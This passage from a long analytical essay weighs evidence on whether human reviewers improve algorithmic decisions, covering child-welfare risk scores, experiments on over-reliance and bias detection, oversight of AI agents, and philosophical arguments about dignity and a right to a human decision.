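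A racial gap in investigations can narrow because an agency investigates fewer Black families or more white ones. In Allegheny, investigations rose mainly among the highest-scoring reports, and the pattern suggests that the tool disproportionately added high-risk white families. Some of them needed attention. Cases in which the county left a family alone and then removed a child within six months fell from 1.50 to 1.17 per 100 reports for white families and from 3.02 to 2.70 for Black families. The absolute improvement was nearly identical, although Rittenhouse and colleagues express the falls as 22 and 11 per cent, which makes white children look like the main beneficiaries.

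They also estimate that unwarranted disparity in investigations fell from roughly 9–10 per cent to 6–7 per cent. However, to compare children in equal danger, they had to measure danger by whether a child was later removed from home, which is close to what the score predicts. If the authorities remove Black children too readily, this measure is biased in the same way as the tool.

Two of the three authors have a stake in the result. Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein built the Allegheny tool under contract, still work with the county, and disclose interests in a data-analytics company. Vaithianathan also led development of the Colorado tool, and together they lead the research programme that includes Grimon and Mills's trial. These interests don't make the findings wrong, but researchers have more choices to make in a before-and-after study than in a randomised trial, so independent replication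 would be especially valuable.

An earlier study of the same tool found no change in the racial gap. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared 12,680 reports from the 19 months before the launch with 10,946 from the 17 months after it:

| Share of reports investigated | Black child involved | Other reports | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 68% | 59% | 9 points |
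| Staff with the tool | 62% | 53% | 9 points |
| Tool alone (estimated) | 66% | 51% | 15 points |

The disagreement is hard to resolve. Rittenhouse and colleagues had almost ten years of data, compared with Fogliato and colleagues' three, and could detect smaller changes. The two teams also evidently counted different reports, because staff investigated 44 per cent of them in one study and about 60 per cent in the other. Rittenhouse and colleagues found the largest change among reports with the highest predicted risk of removal. The gap also appears to narrow for these reports in Fogliato and colleagues' estimates, but that result could easily be due to chance. Both studies are consistent with a modest narrowing among high-risk families, but neither strongly supports a lasting one across all families.

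### What staff did when the score was wrong

After the launch, a glitch caused some of the tool's database queries to return zeros, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. This also let Fogliato and colleagues study errors that no agency would introduce on purpose. If staff had followed the tool blindly, they would have neglected families whose scores were too low.

Staff instead investigated families whose scores were too low more often than families with the same true score and no error. The county also offered services to more of these families, or reopened their cases, which suggests that the extra investigations were justified. When the glitch removed a flag that should have made investigation the default, staff investigated at about the same rate as when the flag appeared. They had heard the call and could still open the correct records, so they had good ways to notice errors.

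This is better evidence for premise 2 than anything from the hiring experiments, but it has limits. The glitch was not random, and families with wrong scores may have been unusual in ways that staff would have noticed anyway. Most errors were also small, with only about a tenth of scores off by more than 5 points. Staff may have been worse at resisting errors in the other direction, when the tool displayed a flag it should not have. They investigated the 41 families affected more often than similar ones, and the investigations seemed less likely to lead to services. This suggests automation bias when overriding a flag requires a supervisor's approval, but 41 cases are too few to be sure.

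The last row of the table concerns a separate question, whether staff make the tool fairer. Cheng and colleagues (2022) also compared staff with the algorithm alone. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) reports their finding that the tool's own decisions would have been racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding mistakes. Rittenhouse and colleagues object that this comparison is purely theoretical, since nobody designed the tool to work unsupervised. That is true, but anyone deciding whether to require a human needs the comparison, even if it has to be hypothetical.

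A better objection is that a fall from 15 points to 9 doesn't show that staff recognised unfair scores. Their gap was already 9 points before they had the tool. If they mostly went on judging cases as before, the gap would stay near 9 even if no one corrected an unfair score. Fogliato and colleagues found no sign that staff gave the score different weight for Black children, and attribute the smaller gap to the other information staff used. So staff did limit the disparity that automation would have brought, but perhaps only because they did not rely much on the tool.

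### Other counties

The second randomised trial covered 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, report that supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for lower-risk children. They also found a fall in later reports of maltreatment and no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

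This supports the claim that a score need not make things worse, which is weaker than premise 4. The score also helped in a different way than in Colorado, because in Northampton the extra intervention went to the children with the highest scores. Later reports may have fallen partly because children in foster care were no longer at home, where neighbours might worry about them.

Effects elsewhere have been smaller. In another large western county, staff could see a score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that access to the score modestly reduced investigations of low-risk families, but the effect faded after the early months. Records from before the tool was introduced do not show which meetings took place in the morning, so the comparison is weaker than a trial. The fading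 is still a reason for caution about premise 5, and it resembles the rebound in Allegheny.

Haim and Vaithianathan also describe two studies of scores that staff use after an investigation has begun. One found that investigations of poorer families rose in some counties, while disparities fell in others. The other, which covered 121 counties, found smaller racial gaps but possibly more intervention in low-income families.

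### Fairer decisions in an unfair system

Some critics would not accept a smaller gap as success. They argue that child protection already watches poor and Black families too closely, and that a tool built on its records uses past surveillance to justify more. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* reports the argument that investigations are themselves a risk to families, who face arbitrary decisions, and that the Allegheny tool builds in these biases. The tool draws on jail, court, public welfare and mental health records. A family that can pay for private drug treatment probably appears in them less often than one that depends on the county.

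If the critics are right, equal treatment is the wrong goal. An agency can close a racial gap by investigating more white families, as Allegheny seems partly to have done. A Black mother who gets an unjustified visit is no better off when more white mothers get one too. A screening tool also cannot change who gets reported, a limitation that Rittenhouse and colleagues acknowledge.

Defenders reply that agencies will investigate families with or without a score, so the tools should be compared with unaided staff, who have biases of their own. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021) reports that in some studies, families and child welfare workers saw considerable benefit in certain proposed uses of these tools.

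The reply is strongest for Colorado, where the tool did not increase the number of investigations and the evidence that children were safer comes from hospitals, not from the agency's own files. It is weaker for Northampton, where staff who had the score took more children from their homes. Those removals may have protected the children, but critics fear that a tool will encourage this kind of coercion.

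Neither trial can settle the deeper disagreement, because both compared an agency that had a score with the same agency without one. Neither tested a smaller agency or more money for poor parents, and hospital records do not capture a family's fear of losing a child. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite recent evidence that poverty is a cause of maltreatment and not merely associated with it. If that is right, a county might protect more children by supporting their parents than by choosing more accurately whom to investigate.

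## What makes a combination help or fail

Staff in Allegheny County noticed when the tool's scores were wrong, but the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment followed a discriminatory AI as often as a fair one. Premise 5, that the benefits hold in ordinary working life, therefore depends on why some combinations succeed and others fail.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured how well people, an AI and the two together did the same task. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, though journals may have favoured studies that found such gains. But people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever did better.

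The best predictor of whether a combination helped was whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations. In one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. At identifying birds, people were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

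Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. If so, premise 2 is hardest to satisfy where the algorithm does better than the staff, which is also where it is most attractive. The type of task mattered too. Combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations when people chose between fixed options, as judges and caseworkers usually do, but not when they created something.

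These figures measure performance, not fairness. A combination can be less accurate than the algorithm and still have a smaller disparity, or the reverse. *Man and machine*, a 2026 review of AI in the courts, describes an experiment by Green and Chen that measured both. Advice from an algorithm made people's predictions about defendants more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's own. The advice also lowered false positives for both Black and white defendants, but for high-risk defendants its effect differed by race.

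Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026) used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results where the AI was also tested alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

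### Why one case rarely reveals unfairness

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, use signal detection theory to separate two things that affect a reviewer's decisions. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell fair outputs from unfair ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer reports a problem, given the same evidence. Reducing both missed problems and false alarms requires better sensitivity. A warning to be more suspicious changes only response bias, so the reviewer will catch more unfair outputs but also raise more false alarms.

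To detect unfairness, reviewers also need a standard for what counts as unfair and evidence that bears on it. One case usually provides little. Suppose a fair algorithm wrongly refuses loans to 20 per cent of creditworthy applicants in every group, while a biased one refuses 20 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. A reviewer looks at creditworthy applicants from group B and raises the alarm if the number of refusals reaches a set level:

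| Creditworthy group B applicants seen | Refusals needed for an alarm | Chance of alarm, biased algorithm | Chance of alarm, fair algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30% | 20% |
| 20 | 5 | 76% | 37% |
| 100 | 25 | 89% | 13% |
| 400 | 100 | 99% | 1% |

A reviewer who sees a single wrong refusal can correct it, but can hardly tell whether it came from bias or an ordinary mistake. If a bank divides 400 such cases among 20 reviewers, each will often misjudge whether the algorithm is biased, even though the bank's combined records would make the bias obvious. The example also makes the reviewers' task easier by assuming that they know which applicants are creditworthy and how often a fair algorithm would refuse them. At Jobindex, the gap between women and men became visible only when Kaya and Bogers added up tens of thousands of searches.

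### Standards, training and feedback

People can do quite well on single cases if they have a clear standard. In *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (2026), Jakob, Shechter and colleagues had participants learn a company's rule for pay rises by predicting its decisions from three performance scores and then seeing the answers, until they got 18 of 20 consecutive predictions right. Participants then reviewed 256 close calls, this time with names and faces, and flagged decisions that might be biased. Half the deserving women had been denied a rise, and half the undeserving men had received one.

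The average sensitivity and response bias in the first experiment imply that participants caught about three-quarters of the unjust decisions and wrongly flagged about one in six of the just ones. This is much better than guessing, and it suggests that telling reviewers when an override is justified could help. But if an agency can state its rule this precisely, a computer could check it, so human reviewers are most needed where nobody can write the rule down.

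Participants' suspicions also depended on what they expected discrimination to look like. They flagged refusals more readily than undeserved rises, and were especially suspicious when a woman was refused or a man got a rise. In a second experiment, Jakob and colleagues reversed the company's bias for some participants, so that it favoured women. The extra suspicion on women's behalf mostly disappeared, but participants did not become equally suspicious on men's behalf. Reviewers may therefore need guidance on unfamiliar forms of unfairness as well as the ones they already look for.

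Experience with an algorithm is not enough to teach people when to override it. An article in The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people did not learn over several rounds to ignore poor recommendations, even when they were given an explanation of how the algorithm worked. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that training overseers and showing them the system's confidence can help, but not consistently.

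Training can also just make people more sceptical. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), He and colleagues found that an exercise exposing a model's weaknesses made people rely on the model less in general, instead of helping them rely on it in the right cases. In signal detection terms, the exercise changed people's response bias but not their sensitivity.

In principle, feedback on results should work better, because it shows reviewers which of their overrides were mistakes. But the selective labels problem makes that feedback one-sided. If managers hear only about bad hires, they may learn to reject more people without getting better at choosing.

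### Judging before or after the advice

People tend to stay close to the first number they see, which psychologists call anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested this with numbers that did not come from an AI. Some participants saw a number before the background information for an estimate, and others saw it afterwards. Estimates moved closer to the number when it came first. For a true answer of 100 and a shown number of 200, the average results correspond to estimates of 149 when the number came first and 132 when it came second.

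This suggests that staff should study a case before they see a score, but doing so will not make them independent of the score. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 people estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and in their final estimates they gave the AI's advice almost as much weight as their own initial judgement. They moved towards the advice whether it would improve their estimate or make it worse.

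A stronger measure is to make people think before they can use the advice, for instance by requiring their own answer first. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that such measures reduce over-reliance but people like them less than easier interfaces.

Designers can also have AI help people explore the evidence without recommending an answer. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some had no AI, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70 per cent of the time, and some could use AI only to explore the evidence. Accuracy was about the same in every group. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, while those who could only explore the evidence needed about as much as people without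 AI.

Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a "hidden bias". In child protection, a similar shift would mean missing fewer endangered children but investigating more safe families, which an overall accuracy figure could hide. The lower threshold is not necessarily worse, however, because people without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present. The paper also reports that experts were as susceptible as novices, but its participants were members of the public who differed in how much they knew about the task, so this finding is weak evidence about judges or social workers.

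Two of the premises are in tension. People can catch an algorithm's mistakes (premise 2) only if they keep a view of their own, but an algorithm can limit their bias (premise 4) only if it changes that view. The Colorado teams heard the full report before they looked up the score, which at least gave them a chance to form their own view and then reconsider it.

A person's own view is most worth protecting when it rests on information the algorithm lacks. In the bird experiment, people and the AI judged the same pictures, so the gain came from differences in how they judged them. A caseworker with extra information has more to add, though the weaker bail judges used theirs badly. An agency could ask staff to record the fact behind each override and later check whether facts of that kind predicted outcomes.

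### Explanations that expose or hide the use of gender

An explanation could help a reviewer by showing that an algorithm relied on something it should have ignored. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022) tested this in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher, and an AI recommended an answer for each. The AI was wrong six times, always in line with gender stereotypes. It labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

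A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlighted words related to the job, such as "research". The rest saw highlighted words associated with gender, such as "she" or "husband". The words came from two different AI models, but both models gave the same 14 recommendations.

Without explanations, participants mistook 41 per cent of the women professors for teachers, compared with 22 per cent of the men. Explanations that highlighted gendered words cut this gap from 19.3 to 9.7 percentage points, while those that highlighted job-related words widened it. Accuracy was between 57 and 59 per cent in all three groups. People who saw gendered words highlighted overrode more of the AI's recommendations, but were no better at choosing which ones to override. The gap shrank because they classified more women as professors, correctly or not, and also mistook more male professors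 for teachers.

The gendered explanations made decisions fairer, as measured by equal error rates. But the result also suggests that people struggle to recognise unfair advice. Participants rated the AI that used job-related words as fairer than the one that used gendered words (3.5 against 2.5 out of 5), although their recommendations were identical and so equally biased. A company could therefore make a biased system look acceptable to its own reviewers by having it rely on words that do not obviously reveal gender.

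Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a more encouraging result. They asked 48 people to make parole decisions alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The gap between a participant's parole denial rates for Black and white candidates averaged 27 percentage points when deciding alone, 19 with recommendations, and 14 with recommendations and the chart.

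But participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and the researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of its direction. Chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. Someone who tossed a coin for every case would have an average gap of 27 points over 8 decisions, 20 over 16 and 14 over 32, almost exactly what the researchers found. This match suggests that the unequal numbers of decisions mattered, although Daish and colleagues had concluded from an earlier simulation that they would not. It also suggests that the study provides little evidence that the charts made anyone fairer.

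The evidence on whether explanations improve accuracy is also mixed. They made no detectable difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis, but were associated with larger gains over people alone in the second. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that explanations can produce such gains by persuading people to trust an AI blindly, which helps as long as the AI is usually right. It finds that the common kind of explanation, which shows how much each factor mattered, rarely helps people and AI do better together than either does alone.

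### Time, effort and caseload

Checking advice usually takes longer than accepting it. In the tissue study, time pressure raised the weight people gave the AI's advice from 0.48 to 0.54. If the AI's estimate is 20 percentage points above the person's own, this moves the final answer by only about 1 point, so time pressure seems to have made an existing tendency slightly worse. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), on emergency medicine, cites studies in which people relied more on an AI when they had little time with a case before seeing its advice, and followed it less blindly when they had enough time afterwards.

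More time may not help in every way. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people made medical diagnoses faster when they had AI support, though higher stakes slowed them down. When stakes were low, people who took longer were better at keeping a correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong, but worse at accepting correct advice. The experiment did not assign people to take more or less time, so these differences may have arisen because the slower people were more independent.

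Even a little extra effort can affect whether people correct an algorithm. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had extracted from company reports, and they were less likely to correct the AI when a correction took extra work. An agency that lets staff accept a score with one click but requires a written justification to override it should expect fewer overrides, including good ones. Requiring a reason for both choices would remove this imbalance but slow the process.

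In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who explored the evidence without a recommendation took 48.5 seconds per case, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received one. An office that switched to the slower design without hiring more staff would get through about 60 cases in the time it used to spend on 100. If managers then told staff to keep up the old pace, the design might lose its benefits.

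### Discussing cases and auditing overrides

Group discussion can bring out information that one person missed, and members' opposite biases may cancel out. Suppose three reviewers each have a 60 per cent chance of recognising an unfair recommendation. A majority will recognise it 65 per cent of the time if their mistakes are independent, but only 60 per cent of the time if they all make the same mistakes.

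Earlier research that Daish and colleagues cite found that groups can reduce social bias and improve accuracy, but that the desire for consensus can hinder both. Showing everyone the same score at the start of a meeting probably makes their mistakes more alike. The Colorado trial cannot show how much discussion contributed, because teams made the decisions both with and without the tool.

An agency has to audit overrides to find patterns spread over hundreds of cases, because discussing cases one at a time won't reveal them. The audit would compare how often staff overturn the same advice for different groups, and how often those overrides turn out to be right. The agency could also insert test cases with known errors, which would avoid the selective labels problem because the auditors know the correct answer. Allegheny's glitch was an accidental test of this kind.

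*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes an automated monitor that flags potentially unfair outputs for human reviewers to examine more closely. The monitor could give reviewers comparisons that a single case lacks, but they would then have to decide when to trust it.

Agencies can also test the combination of person and algorithm before using it. The Parliament Magazine's article calls for randomised trials of human oversight, and for withholding a biased system if people cannot correct it. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum write that checklists are simple but may not work, while proper tests are expensive and have to cover many settings.

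### When the adviser is a language model or an agent

With a risk score, a person still has to read the file and write the reasons. A language model can do both, and an agent (a system that carries out many steps by itself) can also act on the result. As these systems improve, they will outperform people at more tasks, and on such tasks adding a person has tended to make performance worse than the AI's alone.

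Advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people said they didn't know 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. Paying people for accuracy made them override the advice more often and improved their accuracy, but they still said they didn't know only 7 per cent of the time. For a caseworker or judge, "I don't know" is often the right response, because it leads to another phone call or a request for documents.

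*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied how people check whether debt-collection claims meet the requirements for a court to rule against someone who has not responded. Reviewers tended to over-rely on the AI's incorrect recommendations. When the AI was wrong, people working without it were slightly more likely to get the answer right. A separate check of 155 cases found that average accuracy was equivalent across gender and racial groups to within 2 percentage points. A system can pass such a check and still have reviewers who miss its mistakes, whichever group a case involves.

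Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents produce plans, intermediate steps and messages faster than a person can examine them, while repeatedly asking for approval. People get used to approving and stop paying attention. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. Over time, people who delegate the work may also lose the skills they need to check it.

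This is a position paper, and much of its evidence on agents comes from programmers, who can run the code to see if it works. An official reviewing an agent's recommendation to stop someone's benefits has no such test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important steps, rotating reviewers to limit fatigue, and regular practice without the AI.

Organisations already depend heavily on this kind of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 per cent of which relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. It also describes two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To make 76 per cent of results reliable, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's, a difference of 96 cases in every thousand. An agency that compared the systems on accuracy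 alone would miss this difference. It would also need separate figures for each group of people subject to the decisions, because reviewers could reach 76 per cent overall while most of the remaining errors affected one group.

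## Human dignity as a reason for human decisions

If AI keeps improving, human reviewers may eventually make most of its decisions worse, and better outcomes will then be a reason to remove them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect the outcome-based case for human judgement to "wear thin", and look for one that would hold even if AI decided better. Many people appeal to dignity, and think it is wrong for a machine to decide whether someone goes to prison or loses custody of a child, even if it decides well.

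### What dignity is

Dignity is the standing of someone owed respect, and everyone has it no matter how others treat them. A caseworker who sneers at a claimant behind her back violates the claimant's dignity without reducing it, and wrongs her even if she never finds out.

Schopenhauer called dignity "the shibboleth of all the perplexed and empty-headed moralists". Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, is wary of the word because writers use it for so many things. A 2011 survey that Huq cites found five meanings in US Supreme Court opinions alone, including the status of an institution and personal integrity.

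Dignity is different from autonomy, privacy and good treatment. Autonomy is a person's ability to run their own life. Prison takes most of that away, but a court can imprison someone after a fair trial without disrespecting them. Privacy is control over who knows what about you, and it can conflict with dignity, because a claimant who wants an official to consider her whole situation has to tell a stranger about her illness and her debts. Good treatment means politeness or a favourable result, and someone can receive either without being respected. An official can smile while ignoring everything an applicant says, and a bank can approve a loan by mistake.

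### Four demands

People who object to algorithms on grounds of dignity are usually making at least one of four demands.

Kant argued that we should not treat people merely as a means. The word "merely" matters, because a bank uses its borrowers to make a profit without insulting them. Germany's Constitutional Court applied a related idea in 2006, when it struck down a law that allowed the state to shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances. A welfare agency would arguably break Kant's rule if it knew that its software wrongly cut off 50 families a month, and left it running because finding them would cost more than their benefits were worth.

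In a weak form, judging people as individuals means using all the relevant information reasonably available about a person, not just group statistics. In a strong form, it means deciding each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls the strong form individual justice and argues that only human judgement can meaningfully provide it.

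A person affected by a decision should be able to give their side of the story and learn why the decision was made. Supporters of this demand think it matters even when nothing the person says could change the result.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson use the term "role-reversibility" for the principle that whoever judges a defendant should be someone who could be in the defendant's place. Jurors meet this standard because they could become defendants themselves, which a sentencing algorithm never will. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when robots can also be put on trial.

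### From respect to a right

Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, explores the part that dignity has played in data protection law on automated decisions. The moral argument behind a right to a human decision has five steps:

1. When a decision gravely affects someone, that person has a claim to respectful consideration as well as to a correct result.
2. Respectful consideration requires individual justice, role-reversibility or both.
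3. A machine cannot provide them.
4. A human decision-maker can.
5. The claim is important enough to justify a right to a human decision, even if people make more mistakes.

Binns's argument about individual justice and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument about role-reversibility are two ways to defend the second and third steps. Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, makes a case close to Binns's. Courts have traditionally judged a person by carefully evaluating that person, whereas a predictive algorithm's authority comes from patterns in a population. Geddes thinks this is incompatible with the law's commitment to individualised justice.

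The fourth step is weaker than it looks because it is only about whether a human *can* give respectful consideration. A right to a human decision therefore guarantees a decision-maker who is capable of respect but may not show it.

### People generalise too

Nobody could predict anything about a stranger without generalising. A Colorado social worker who doubts a report because the caller is in a custody fight is generalising from other callers, and a judge who is lenient with a weeping defendant relies on an idea of what weeping usually means. Huq adds that governments already rely on population-wide evidence when they require everyone to wear seat belts, and sees no obvious reason why such evidence should be unacceptable in a prediction about bail.

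Individual justice therefore can't require people to stop generalising. A more defensible claim is that a person can notice when a fact outside the usual list matters. A typical risk tool gives the same score to any two people with the same recorded history. A caseworker might learn that one of them missed three appointments while caring for a dying parent, and decide that this should count even though no form has a field for it.

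That is an advantage over a score from 1 to 20, but less clearly one over a language model, which can read a letter about the dying parent and respond to it. People may disagree about whether the model understands the letter, but it isn't limited to a fixed list of inputs, so that limit is no longer a good reason to think machines can't respond to unexpected facts.

Individual evidence matters most when the question is what somebody did. Huq borrows an example from philosophers who study statistical evidence. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Someone who looks at the screen and someone who only knows the percentage may both correctly believe that it is blue, but only the first person's belief depends on the screen's actual colour.

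An agency that fined everyone with a high fraud score would be like the person who hasn't looked. It would fine some people whether or not they had cheated. Huq objects to this kind of evidence because it weakens deterrence, which Huq regards as the state's concern and not the individual's. But honest claimants have a strong interest in being able to avoid a fine by staying honest. That interest is a good reason for an agency like Michigan's to require evidence of what each person did before it finds fraud, though it isn't by itself a reason for a human to examine that evidence.

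Binns also points out that individual justice has to coexist with consistency, which suffers if two officials respond differently to the same story, and that people may have unequal access to individual justice. Suppose an algorithm refuses 500 people in each of two groups, and a human reviewer overturns 40 per cent of the refusals that people challenge. If 100 people challenge in one group and 25 in the other, the reviewer will overturn 40 refusals in the first group and 10 in the second, despite treating every challenge alike. The agency could review every refusal, but would then have less time for each. Binns had already warned in a talk, *Human judgements in AI loops* (2020), that adding a human reviewer might raise more ethical questions than it resolves.

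### Changing places

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions should be exposed to decisions of the same kind. This principle, role-reversibility, doesn't depend on people being good at judging. A juror deciding whether to convict a neighbour should be able to think "there but for the grace of God", and the verdict then counts as citizens governing themselves. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson accept that juries weren't created for this reason, but argue that it explains some of the jury's main features and is among the best reasons to keep it.

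Role-reversibility, the idea that decision-makers could find themselves subject to the same kind of decision, fits juries better than it fits most of the decisions that algorithms now inform. An immigration judge who is a citizen can't be deported, and a rich loan officer may never need a small loan. If dignity required role-reversibility everywhere, many human decision-makers would also fail to meet the requirement.

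Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility serves further aims, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the aim is to stop the powerful from imposing burdens they will never bear, it might be enough for legislators to be subject to the same sentencing algorithm as everyone else. Someone who values citizens judging one another for its own sake won't accept any substitute, but this view is very close to assuming that the judge must be human, and a sceptic will want a reason for that assumption.

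In a sequel, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that mercy is central to a humane legal system, and that nobody could automate it, even in principle. The argument has some merit. If a programmer wrote a rule that cut sentences by a fifth for parents of young children, those parents would get the reduction automatically, so it would no longer be mercy.

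Huq had already objected that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. But people can have a right to ask for something without a right to receive it, as when they apply for a pardon. A more serious worry is that the power to be merciful is also a power to be harsh, as some bail judges were to unrelated defendants after one person allegedly committed a violent crime.

### Huq's case against the right

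Huq finds no general justification for a right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead.

Part of the argument is that a human's decision may be less respectful than a machine's. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger may hear about someone's failings in public, judge them within minutes and take a dislike to them. A machine is impersonal and doesn't look down on anybody. Huq thinks many people might keep more of their dignity by avoiding human scrutiny.

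Huq also doubts that a right to a hearing would do much good overall. Catherine Taylor, of Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the error was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. Her case seems clearly to support human review, but Huq points out that people whom a machine has rightly refused would appeal too, and some would win. Wealth and education may also be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case are.

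Huq's main example of harmful discretion is federal sentencing. After the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges grew sharply, and some studies also found wider racial gaps. Huq would rather fix a faulty system than help the people it harms one at a time.

This is a good argument about the total number of errors, but dignity concerns how each person is treated. Someone who has wrongly lost housing assistance wants an answer about her own case, and a low error rate doesn't give her one. Huq replies that a mistake is not necessarily a wrong, since even criminal courts accept that they will convict some innocent people. That is true, but they convict defendants only after offering them a hearing.

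Huq's stronger argument is that governments often act without giving reasons. The Supreme Court doesn't explain why it declines to hear a case, and legislatures pass laws that change people's lives without justifying them to each person affected. But withholding reasons can be common and still disrespectful, particularly when the decision takes away someone's income or liberty.

Huq suggests that if reasons and accuracy don't require a human, the case for one may rest on little more than an aesthetic preference for dealing with people, which our children may not share. This dismisses the preference too quickly, because signs of respect often depend on convention. Turning your back on someone who is speaking is insulting only because people take it that way, but it is still insulting. If people now see being sentenced to prison by a machine as a sign that they don't matter, the state has some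 reason to have a judge sentence them instead, for as long as that convention lasts.

The dignity argument also has to be weighed against the harm of waiting for a human decision. *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) cites backlogs of 30 million court cases in India and 100 million in Brazil. It isn't obvious that someone who waits ten years for a judge is shown more respect than someone who gets a reasoned answer from a machine within a week.

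### Three ways to lose a benefit

Suppose a woman learns that she will lose her disability benefit. The agency might have reached this decision in any of three ways:

- A machine that is more accurate than the agency's staff decided. It tells her which facts led to the result, invites her to correct them or add others, and changes its decision when her answer warrants it.
- A machine proposed the decision, and an official approved it after ten seconds without opening her file.
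- An official with full discretion decided. This official spent an hour with her and wrote a page of reasons, but thinks that people like her are scroungers and had made the decision before she sat down.

| Demand | Machine with full reasons | Ten-second approval | Hostile official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not treated merely as a means | Met, if the agency cares about its mistakes | Doubtful | Not met |
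| Judged as an individual | Met in the weak form | Not met by the official | Not met |
| Heard and given reasons | Met, unless hearing requires a person | Not met | Met in appearance only |
| Judged by someone who could stand in her place | Not met | Met in appearance only | Met |

The machine does better than either official on most counts. If it still fails to respect her dignity, then dignity must require role-reversibility, individual justice in the strong form, or a hearing before someone who can understand what it is like to lose the money. Anyone who thinks dignity always requires a human decision-maker has to defend at least one of these requirements, which are the most disputed parts of the argument.

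An agency that uses a machine to decide someone's case can still show her respect by testing the machine carefully and giving her a chance to respond. Someone might object that respect is an attitude and machines don't have attitudes, but laws don't have them either, and a legislature can still insult people by passing one. Huq observes that people choose an algorithm's data, goal and design, so a right to a human decision is about *when* people take part. Jones likewise argues, in another paper, that humans will always be in the loop.

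The ten-second approval complies with the wording of a right to a human decision but gives the woman almost no benefit. It may even be worse than open automation, because if the signature leads her to believe that somebody thought about her case, she may not ask for a proper review.

The hostile official is a harder case for defenders of the right, because this official has the time and power that the ten-second reviewer lacks, and could also become disabled. Defenders can reply that the right is to a *conscientious* human decision. That is reasonable, but they then concede that it is not enough for a human to decide. A right to a conscientious official is also much harder to enforce than a right to reasons.

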